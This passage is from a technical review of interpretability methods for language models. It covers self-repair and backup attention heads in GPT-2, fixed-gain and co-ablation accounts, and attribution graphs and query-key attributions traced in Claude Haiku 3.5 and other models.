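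The method ranked heads only slightly better than single-head noising. With one setting per model, it averaged 0.65 across five tasks and three models, compared with 0.64 for noising. These scores measure how much performance the model lost when the top-ranked heads were patched. The method's output is also only a ranking, so it doesn't show whether the heads in a set depend on each other or substitute for each other.

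### A replaceable route that is still in use

Even when two routes can replace each other, the model may be using both. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, tested this in small language models made of recurrent modules, which differ from standard transformers. One module stores who holds each object, and another stores where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the modules must exchange information through a shared channel called the workspace.

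He and Wu added a second route between the two modules and switched off the workspace on half of the training examples, so the models learned to work without it. They trained two of these models and tested each on 512 questions.

| Intervention | Correct answers, model 1 | Correct answers, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 364 | 363 |
| Workspace set to zero | 342 | 357 |
| Second route set to zero | 363 | 366 |
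| Both set to zero | 120 | 147 |
| Workspace content from another input | 268 | 279 |
| Second-route content from another input | 240 | 304 |
| Both from another input | 109 | 124 |

When zeros replace the messages, the two routes look almost perfectly interchangeable. Removing either one reduces the number of correct answers by at most 22, while removing both reduces it by 244 in the first model and 216 in the second. When messages from another input replace them instead, the first model looks much closer to ADDER, with separate losses of 96 and 124 and a joint loss of 255. A likely reason is that a zero lets the other route supply the answer, while a message from another input can direct the module to the wrong person. The relation between the same two routes can therefore appear different depending on the ablation.

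To find out whether the second module uses what the workspace carries, He and Wu inserted a message that would lead to a distinctive answer. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu take the first module's message from that other input and insert it into the original run. There are three likely outcomes:

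- "Room" means that the inserted message had no effect on the answer.
- "Kitchen" means that the message contained a finished answer, which the second module passed on.
- "Hospital" means that the second module received Bill's name and looked up his location in its own memory.

The insertion changed the answer to the equivalent of "hospital" in 76 cases in the first model and 134 in the second. Random noise of the same size did so in only 3 and 2 cases. The models were thus using the workspace's content, even though setting the workspace to zero reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6.

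Inserting messages into the second route produced this kind of answer in 171 and 123 cases. Restoring the second module's original memory queries then undid the change in 419 of 420 altered outputs. The same test worked for the workspace, so the two routes converge on the queries the module uses to search its memory.

A small drop in performance after removing a route is weak evidence that the route is inactive, because removal only tests whether the model can perform well without it. Inserting different content into the route tests whether the model uses what the route carries.

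He and Wu trained these models to have a replaceable route, so the results do not show how common such routes are in ordinary language models. They also ran a smaller test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a standard transformer. The model named an object's owner and then looked up that person's code in a table. Replacing the name's internal representation with one from another input raised the number of answers that gave the new person's code from the original table from 12 to 71 out of 128. Ablating the name's keys and values in every layer reduced correct answers only from 100 to 69, so the model had other ways to find the owner.

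## Finding backup paths

After Wang and colleagues found the three name movers in GPT-2 small, they ablated all three at once to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. With the name movers still ablated, they measured every head's direct effect on the output again and picked the eight heads with the largest effects, which are the backup name movers in the IOI map. Researchers call this partial recovery **self-repair**. Because of it, ablating one head at a time hides the importance of both the removed head, because others cover its loss, and those other heads, because they do little while the first head is present.

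In the intact model, four of the eight backups resemble name movers. Two others attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both. One mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to track the subject of each clause and copies the second "John". Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to missing heads, but they left the question open.

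Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal with zeros instead of averages. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%. They also added up each group's direct contribution before and after:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

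The backups gained about 1.1 and the other heads gained slightly more, so the backups account for only about half of the recovery among attention heads. The other heads include the two negative name movers, so some of their gain probably comes from heads that now subtract less.

### Four sources of self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda followed in 2024 with the most systematic study of that period and concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Together with the IOI work, these early studies identified four contributors:

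- Backup heads copy the answer more strongly once the main heads are gone.
- Suppressing heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues showed in 2023 that negative name mover 10.7 lowers the logit of whatever token the model is currently predicting, which they called copy suppression. When the name movers stop promoting "Mary", this head subtracts less from her logit.
- The final layer normalisation rescales what remains. If removing a head makes the final vector 10% shorter, every other contribution grows by about 11%.
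- Some late MLP neurons normally oppose an earlier head's output, and they write less once that head is gone.

Only the backup heads take over the copying. The other three sources raise the logit difference without replacing the missing head.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each source supplies. They damage the heads that retrieve the right name and split the outcome as follows:

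$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$H$ is the fall in the logit difference, and $D$ is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lost. $R$ is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract, $B$ is the net change from all other heads and MLPs, including late neurons, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, repair was 0.97 logits, of which $B$ supplied 0.51, $R$ 0.32 and $N$ about 0.14. The suppressing heads had subtracted only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so they could release little more. With twenty or more heads removed, $B$ was at least twice $R$.

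### Conditional co-ablation

To find backups systematically, Gong and colleagues compare each head's effect with the main heads present and with them removed. For the name movers in GPT-2 small, the procedure is:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and store the logits.
2. Ablate each of the other 141 heads alone and record how far the logits move.
3. Ablate all three name movers together and store the new logits.
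4. Keep the name movers ablated, ablate each of the 141 heads in turn, and record how far the logits move from those in step 3.
5. Subtract each head's effect in step 2 from its effect in step 4, and rank the heads by this growth.

Let $z_M$ be the logits with the set $M$ ablated, and let $S$ be the name movers. The score of head $u$ is

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2\Big]$$

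$p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ in the intact model, and $\bar{v}$ is the average logit change weighted by these probabilities. $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it. Computing it also doesn't require specifying the right answer. Scoring all the heads took 5.7 seconds in GPT-2 small and six minutes in Llama 3.1 8B.

The subtraction removes heads that matter equally in both states. Without it, a head that does unrelated but important work would rank high.

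### Why a dormant backup is invisible in the intact model

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups can't be found by examining heads one at a time in the intact model. Suppose $q$ is 1 while the name movers are present and 0 once they are removed. A backup head and an irrelevant head both have an activation of 1. Writing $b$ for the backup's activation, let the right answer's logit be

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

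| Other head ablated | Logit with name movers | Logit without name movers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 |
| Irrelevant head | 1 | 1 |

While the name movers are present, the two heads have the same activation, and ablating either changes nothing. The backup's gradient is $1 - q$, which is zero here, and the other head's gradient is also zero. Any score based only on activation, ablation effect and gradient therefore ranks the two heads equally. Noising one input at a time misses OR relations like this one for the same reason.

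The proof applies to heads that are completely dormant. The real backups aren't, since they contribute 0.57 to the logit difference even in the intact model. The proof also doesn't cover scores that compare heads with each other. Gong and colleagues tested one that ranks heads by how closely the size of their output tracks the size of the name movers' output.

### How well the procedure finds the IOI backups

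Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by its area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), where 0.5 again means guessing.

| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect with name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Similarity to name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Growth (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

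The top eight heads in the growth ranking included four of the eight known backups, and the top 20 included six. Computing the best attribution score in both states and taking the difference gave 0.938, so the comparison between states matters more than how the effect is measured.

The result depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues sampled 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Rescaling by layer normalisation doesn't explain the result, because recovery rose to 0.983 when they kept the scale factors at their values from the intact model.

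This test is partly circular because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used the intact model alone to build a second reference set of five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. On this set, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983, far above single ablation (0.444) but only slightly above similarity to the name movers' activity in the intact model (0.955).

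Gong and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads compensate for the loss of the name movers. They removed the name movers and held the top eight selected heads at their intact outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the known backups and 0.27 for random heads. Holding the heads chosen by similarity of activity lowered it by 1.97, so a large drop shows that heads matter after the removal but doesn't identify them as backups.

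The selected heads also made the circuit respond more like the full model when the name movers were removed, which is one case of the completeness criterion. The gap between the two responses was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.24 after adding the top eight heads. Adding random heads instead gave a gap of 0.50. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18. However, just one of the top eight heads in this ranking was a known backup, so a smaller gap does not show that the added heads are backups.

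Evidence from other circuits is weaker. Growth correlated positively with independently measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### The fixed-gain account

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later units already oppose the main signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength. On this account, removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like compensation even though ablation doesn't recruit anything.

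To test this, they vary the signal gradually. They take two prompts with opposite answers, $x$ and $x'$, and find the component that carries most of the difference, which they call the core. If $a$ is the core's activation, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(a(x') - a(x)\big)$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core no longer distinguishes the two answers, and −1 when it carries the signal for the opposite answer. At each dose, they measure how much a later unit $r$ supports the right answer by replacing its activation with its value on the other prompt. Their law is

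$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral and $\gamma_r$ is its fixed gain. A unit with a negative gain is a counterweight, and one with a positive gain is a relay.

One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma 2 9B has a gain of −0.727 and, on true statements, an own contribution of −0.332. Together these give a total contribution of −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 with a neutral core and +0.40 with a reversed core. Comparing only the intact and reversed cases could suggest that the neuron had switched from opposing the answer to supporting it, even though its gain stayed the same.

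An ordinary ablation also corresponds to a dose, but the dose varies between prompts. Replacing the core's activation with $v$ gives $\lambda = 2(m - v)/\Delta$, where $m$ is the midpoint of the core's two activations and $\Delta$ is the difference between them. Replacing it with an average gives a dose near zero on a typical prompt, but can still overshoot when $\Delta$ is small.

### Evidence for a fixed gain

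Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters on judging whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. Of 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may not hold for the models as a whole, because the 81 directions came from a list of directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

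The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model, but a quadratic curve fitted the new points better, and so did interpolating between neighbouring measurements. The test shows that the response is smooth and roughly linear, but not that it is exactly linear. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and no longer follows the line.

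In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core, seven of the ten heads tested in later layers followed the law, all with negative gains. Negative name mover 10.7 had a gain of −0.886, seven times the size of the next largest and about 71% of the total for the seven heads. The second negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response that became almost straight when 10.7 was included in the core, which suggests that 11.10 responds to the name movers mainly through 10.7.

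The IOI result supports a fixed gain much more strongly for copy suppression than for backup copying. Only four of the original eight backup heads followed the law (10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9). Heads 10.1 and 10.6 had no measurable gain, and 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the core, so the core can't influence them. The count of seven also depends on the choice of reference run, since all ten heads passed with a different one.

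*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports a broader form of opposition, found without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This pattern develops during training. Strengthening or weakening one layer's output changed the next layer's opposition almost linearly.

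This makes standing opposition more plausible in general, but it can't explain the IOI results, because GPT-2 is one of the two families without the pattern. In the other families, the pattern is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, while the IOI backups are in the last quarter.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Some of Gong and colleagues' own results fit a fixed gain well. They weakened the name movers in steps and measured the average loss from also ablating a backup:

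| Name movers weakened by | Loss from ablating a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

A linear extrapolation from the first step predicts a total increase of 0.060, and the measured increase was 0.057. The backups show no sign of switching on at a threshold.

Even the dormant backup in the proof can have a fixed gain, because "dormant" describes a head's effect in the intact model, while "gain" describes how that effect changes with the signal. The backup's ablation effect is $1 - q$, which is linear in $q$ and equals zero when the name movers are present.

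The two methods select different heads. Conditional co-ablation selects for heads whose effects grow, so it can rank a suppressing head low when that head's effect shrinks. The fixed-gain method gives the same head a large negative gain. A full explanation of the recovery must include both kinds of head.

The accounts differ on whether a head responds differently once the main signal is removed. If the head's gain is fixed, its response to small changes from the intact state should predict its effect after full removal, whereas if removal recruits the head, its response should bend or jump. Researchers have to test each head on each prompt separately, because many jumps at different points can average out to a straight line.

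Head 10.6 is a good candidate for this test. Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers, whereas Ahmad and colleagues found no measurable gain. The interventions may explain the difference. Setting a name mover to zero removes everything it writes, while changing the dose removes only what differs between the two prompts. The studies also measured the head's effect differently, so the test should use the same measure for both interventions.

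An experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that suppressing heads and backups respond to different things. In Pythia models, they removed the retrieval heads' output from the inputs of selected later heads but left it available to the rest of the model. The suppressing heads subtracted less, as they would if they read the signal directly. The backups hardly responded, although they did when the retrieval heads were ablated completely. Most of the backup response must therefore come from other changes in the model, not from a direct connection to the retrieval heads. This doesn't rule out a fixed gain for backups, because Ahmad and colleagues' measure includes indirect routes.

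### Repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared repair in six Pythia models by removing about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each. They chose the heads using one set of prompts and tested them on 2,000 new ones.

| Model | Contribution lost ($D$) | Less suppression ($R$) | Other heads and MLPs ($B$) | Normalisation ($N$) | Fall in logit difference ($H$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
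| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models recovered completely, and their logit differences rose slightly. The three larger ones recovered between 32% and 46% of the loss. Most of this drop in recovery occurred between 1.4B and 2.8B, but with one trained model per size, it is hard to tell how much of it is due to size. Reduced suppression was the main source of repair at 410M, while other heads supplied almost all of it at 1B and 1.4B.

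Part of the explanation is that the largest model has less suppression to release. Copy-suppression heads subtracted about 25% of the intact logit difference in the 410M model but only 5% in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot in their middle layers and need later heads to correct the overshoot. Suppression and overshoot developed broadly together during training, but the researchers did not test whether one causes the other.

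The larger models still have backups. At 12B, attention heads outside the damaged and suppressing groups gained only 0.07 logits overall, but when Gupta and colleagues prevented selected backups from responding, the logit difference fell by a further 0.30. The overall gain may be small because other heads change in the opposite direction and offset the backups. The response is also spread across more heads in the larger model, with 34 heads accounting for 90% of the positive gains at 12B, compared with one at 1B. A search for a few strong backups may therefore miss much of the repair in a large model.

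Milder damage produced a similar pattern. When Gupta and colleagues reduced the precision of the retrieval heads' weights to four bits, 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in the 410M model and 91% in the 12B model.

### A search that found no backup circuit

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for backups in a task about living and non-living things. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the" with something like a storm. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Each circuit restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

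They then removed each circuit's edges and ran the search again on what remained. The best new circuit restored less than 0.05% of the difference in every model. When they removed only the 20 most important edges, the best new circuits restored between 1.6% and 5.6%.

This is good evidence against a compact backup that works independently of the original circuit. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that the search could have missed a more distributed backup, which seems plausible since repair is spread so widely in the largest Pythia model.

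The search could also miss a backup that shares early steps with the main circuit. The connection from the input to the first MLP was among the most important in all four models, and removing it would disable any backup that depends on it. The IOI backups might be hard to find for the same reason, since removing the whole circuit would also remove the earlier heads that process the repeated name. A useful control would be to remove only the three name movers in GPT-2 small and check whether the search finds the eight known backups.

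## Tracing paths between features

The circuits described so far consist mostly of attention heads, and the IOI map leaves out the MLPs. This becomes a problem in larger models, where one head can do several unrelated jobs and MLP layers contain thousands of neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so an edge between two of them can be hard to interpret. Researchers therefore often trace paths between **features**, which are learned directions or units that each represent a recognisable property, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 6".

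Researchers find features by training a second network to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a very long list. A sparse autoencoder does this for the activations at one place in the model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, then scored the features and the edges between them with gradient estimates similar to EAP.

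### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps how features contributed to one output token on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build it from a replacement model, in which sparse features take the place of the MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

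Here $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstructed MLP output. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The largest version for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and its reconstruction error was still 21.7%.

The graph for a prompt then takes six steps:

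1. Run the original model and store its attention patterns and the scale factors from layer normalisation.
2. Replace the MLPs with features, and hold the attention patterns and scale factors at their stored values.
3. Add back whatever each reconstruction missed. These remainders become **error nodes**.
4. Calculate how much each input token, active feature and error node contributes to every later feature and to the output.
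5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Group features with similar roles by hand, then test the proposed paths by changing those features in the original model.

After step 3, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Error nodes have no inputs, so a path traced backwards ends when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues traced an obfuscated request for malware and found that almost all the nodes on the obfuscated words were error nodes. They couldn't find out what had activated the refusal features.

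With the attention patterns and scale factors fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is therefore its activation times a weight, and the contributions add up to the later feature's input $h_t$:

$$c_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s c_{s \to t}$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ includes every route from $s$ to $t$ that runs through the residual stream and the heads' OV matrices without passing through another feature.

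### Branches and convergence in the graph

In an attribution graph, single features can be branch points and convergence points. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and feeds both a "Texas" feature and a "say Austin" feature, with these invented weights:

| Edge | Activation × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" to "Texas" | 2 × 1.5 | 3 |
| "Dallas" to "say Austin" | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |
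| "Texas" to "say Austin" | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| "say a capital" to "say Austin" | 2 × 1 | 2 |

"Dallas" is a branch point, and "say Austin" is a convergence point with a total input of 6. The edges show how much each source contributes, but not whether one source's effect depends on the other. With the same edges, the effect of removing "Texas" depends on the threshold of "say Austin". If the threshold is 2, the activation of "say Austin" falls from 6 to 3, much like ADDER. If it is 4, "say Austin" switches off, much like AND, because the remaining input of 3 is below the threshold.

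To decide what to prune, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide each node's incoming edges by their sum. In the matrix $N$ of these shares, a path's strength is the product of its edges, and the total over all paths is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

In the example, "Dallas" directly supplies one-sixth of the input to "say Austin". It also supplies all the input to "Texas", which supplies three-sixths of the input to "say Austin". The total influence of "Dallas" is therefore $1/6 + 1 \times 3/6 = 2/3$. Taking absolute values keeps opposing branches from cancelling, an advantage over ranking by total effect.

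Pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. The number of nodes left depends heavily on the cutoff. For one prompt about an acronym, the default cutoff left 55 nodes and a looser one left 236.

The choice of replacement model also affects how many steps a path has. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with separate features for each layer's MLP produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer, since one feature can write to every later MLP output. This made the graph much easier to read but hid a loop-like sequence in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer. The simpler graph misrepresents the original model if the same reinforcement happens there.

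Tests in the original model partly support the graphs. One feature's influence on another correlated well with the measured effect of ablating the first (rank correlation 0.72). But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the results diverged more with each layer, so long paths are less certain than short ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they describe, including the next two, come from that quarter.

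### Two paths for 36 + 59

Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. In its attribution graph, the token for each number is a branch point, where some features respond to the number's last digit and others to its approximate size.

On the size path, a feature for adding a number near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That feature feeds one for a sum near 92. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 feed a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which feeds a feature for a sum ending in 5. The paths then converge on features for a sum ending in 95 and on the output. The size estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.

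The lookup step is necessary because of how a feature combines its inputs. Before the threshold, a feature that reads two numbers $a$ and $b$ receives a sum of separate contributions, $f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + k$, where $k$ is a constant. It follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

No single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, because a feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model can instead use lookup features that each require a particular pair of digits, like an AND. A later feature for "ends in 5" can then respond to any suitable pair, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, like an OR.

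To test the two paths, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Inhibiting the last-digit feature of either number suppressed the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Inhibiting the features for the numbers' approximate sizes did the opposite. This is good evidence that the paths are largely separate until they converge.

The outputs fit this account only roughly. With "ends in 6" inhibited, the model confidently answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, inhibiting "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Both wrong answers kept the tens digit, which the size path supplies. A negative activation is a stronger intervention than an ablation, because it pushes later features away from their usual values instead of only removing the feature's contribution. The tests therefore show what each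 path can affect, but not how much it contributes at its normal strength.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also a branch point across tasks. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicts the year 1995. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so working out the year means adding 36 and 59. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. Inhibiting the feature for 6 and 9 had only a weak direct effect on the output, but the indirect effect through the features for the sum was strong enough to change the prediction.

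In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 have two opposing effects. By default they promote the answer "9", but when other features indicate that the expression continues, the features for 4 + 5 also feed later features that use 9 as an intermediate result.

### From Dallas to Austin

Completing the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" seems to require two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but a model could also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph for Claude Haiku 3.5 contains both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin", and a direct path also links "Dallas" to "say Austin". A third path runs from "capital" through "say a capital" and joins the others at "say Austin".

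Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group of features in turn. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

A more specific test replaced the intermediate step, "Texas", with "California". The researchers collected the "California" features that were active when the prompt mentioned Oakland, then activated them on the Dallas prompt while inhibiting the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento". A general disruption would be unlikely to produce the capital of the inserted state, so this is strong evidence that later components use the state to find the capital. Similar swaps with places that aren't US states needed larger activations, which suggests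 that those features fit this circuit less well.

The swap also shows that the two-step path can outweigh the direct one, since "Dallas" was still active when the model named Sacramento. Measuring how much the direct path contributes in the unmodified model would require a path-specific test, such as inhibiting "Dallas" while holding "Texas" at its normal activation.

Franco and colleagues traced the same prompt in Gemma-2 2B with ACC++, which follows the signals that make heads attend where they do. "State" connects to "containing", which connects to "Dallas". Separately, head 16.3 connects "capital" to the final "is". MLP 17 then writes a signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas" for its geographic associations. Head 18.5 moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt, where MLPs 18 and 21 and head 22.0 reinforce it.

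| | Attribution graph | ACC++ trace |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Gemma-2 2B |
| Nodes | groups of features | heads and MLPs at particular tokens |
| Explains attention | no | yes |
| Traces steps through MLPs | yes, through features | no |
| Separate "Texas" step | yes | none described |

Gemma may compute "Texas" as an intermediate step rather than use a shortcut, even though the step is missing from its trace. MLPs at "Dallas" may have computed the state and its capital before head 18.5 read that position, and ACC++ would not show this. The two traces could show different parts of similar computations, although the models may also solve the problem differently.

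### What one edge can hide

An edge in an attribution graph can combine millions of routes. A signal between features at different tokens has to pass through at least one attention head, and it can pass through several in sequence. With 12 heads per layer and six layers between the features, there are $13^6$, or about 4.8 million, combinations, because at each layer the signal can pass through one of the 12 heads or skip them all. The edge's weight is the sum of the routes' contributions, so contributions with opposite signs can cancel.

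Assigning each edge to a single head would not solve this. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features that model an attention layer by moving information between tokens. Restricting each feature to one head made the features harder to interpret, and typically required two to four times as many active features for an equally accurate reconstruction. These preliminary experiments suggest that models often spread one attention function over several heads.

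Fixed attention patterns hide even more of the computation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude Haiku 3.5 predicts "Sally". The graph has a direct edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it attended to that token. The standard account of induction relies mainly on key composition, which the graph leaves out. A graph of the IOI task could likewise show "Mary" feeding the output, but not how the S-inhibition heads changed the name movers' queries.

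Ameisen and colleagues also held attention patterns fixed when they tested their graphs, so those tests can't reveal the missing routes either. They acknowledge that the graphs are essentially useless for many prompts where the important computation happens in attention.

### Query-key attributions

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restore part of this information. They expand a head's attention score as in the four-term example for a two-layer model, but with features in place of whole head outputs. If the stream at the query position is a sum of features $f_i$ with activations $a_i$, and the stream at the key position is a sum of features $g_j$ with activations $b_j$, multiplying out gives

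$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \big(f_i^\top W_{QK}\, g_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Each term is a **query-key attribution**, which is the contribution of one pair of features.

The method also separates the heads that carry an edge. To avoid the millions of routes, Kamath and colleagues place sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer. The attention part of an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then a sum with one term per head:

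$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\big)\, A^{h}_{ts}$$

Here $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the features' directions, and $A^{h}_{ts}$ is how much head $h$ attends from $t$'s position to $s$'s position. The disadvantage is that steps through MLPs are no longer linear, so their attributions may hold only very close to the original prompt.

In one example, Claude Haiku 3.5 must answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answers "Yes", and it answers "No" if the colour is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this. In both cases, features at "banana" passed information to the position of the colour word, but they didn't explain the difference in answers by themselves. With yellow, they activated a feature for plausible properties, and with red, they activated one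 for statements that don't fit.

The explanation was in the heads. One group, the concordance heads, carried the edge for yellow, and another group, the discordance heads, carried it for red. The pair of features determined which group attended:

| Colour in the query, with "banana" in the key | Concordance heads' score | Discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | raised | lowered |
| Red | lowered | raised |

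"Banana" is therefore a branch point whose active branch depends on the colour. An ordinary attribution graph can show that different features receive output from "banana" in the two prompts, but not what causes the change.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues used the yellow prompt and changed only the query input to these two groups of heads, inhibiting one "yellow" feature and activating one "red" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head from either group could also reverse the answer, although changing "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention. The same groups help check sums such as "18+5=23?", so they are not specific to colours.

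On the Aunt Sally prompt, the researchers weakened features for the name of an aunt or uncle in the keys of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. To get this result, they had to change about 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. This suggests that later heads had been compensating, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

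Query-key attributions explain a head's scores but not how tokens compete for its attention. The method calculates the scores for all positions, but an investigator still has to look for competing effects by hand.

### Training models with fewer connections

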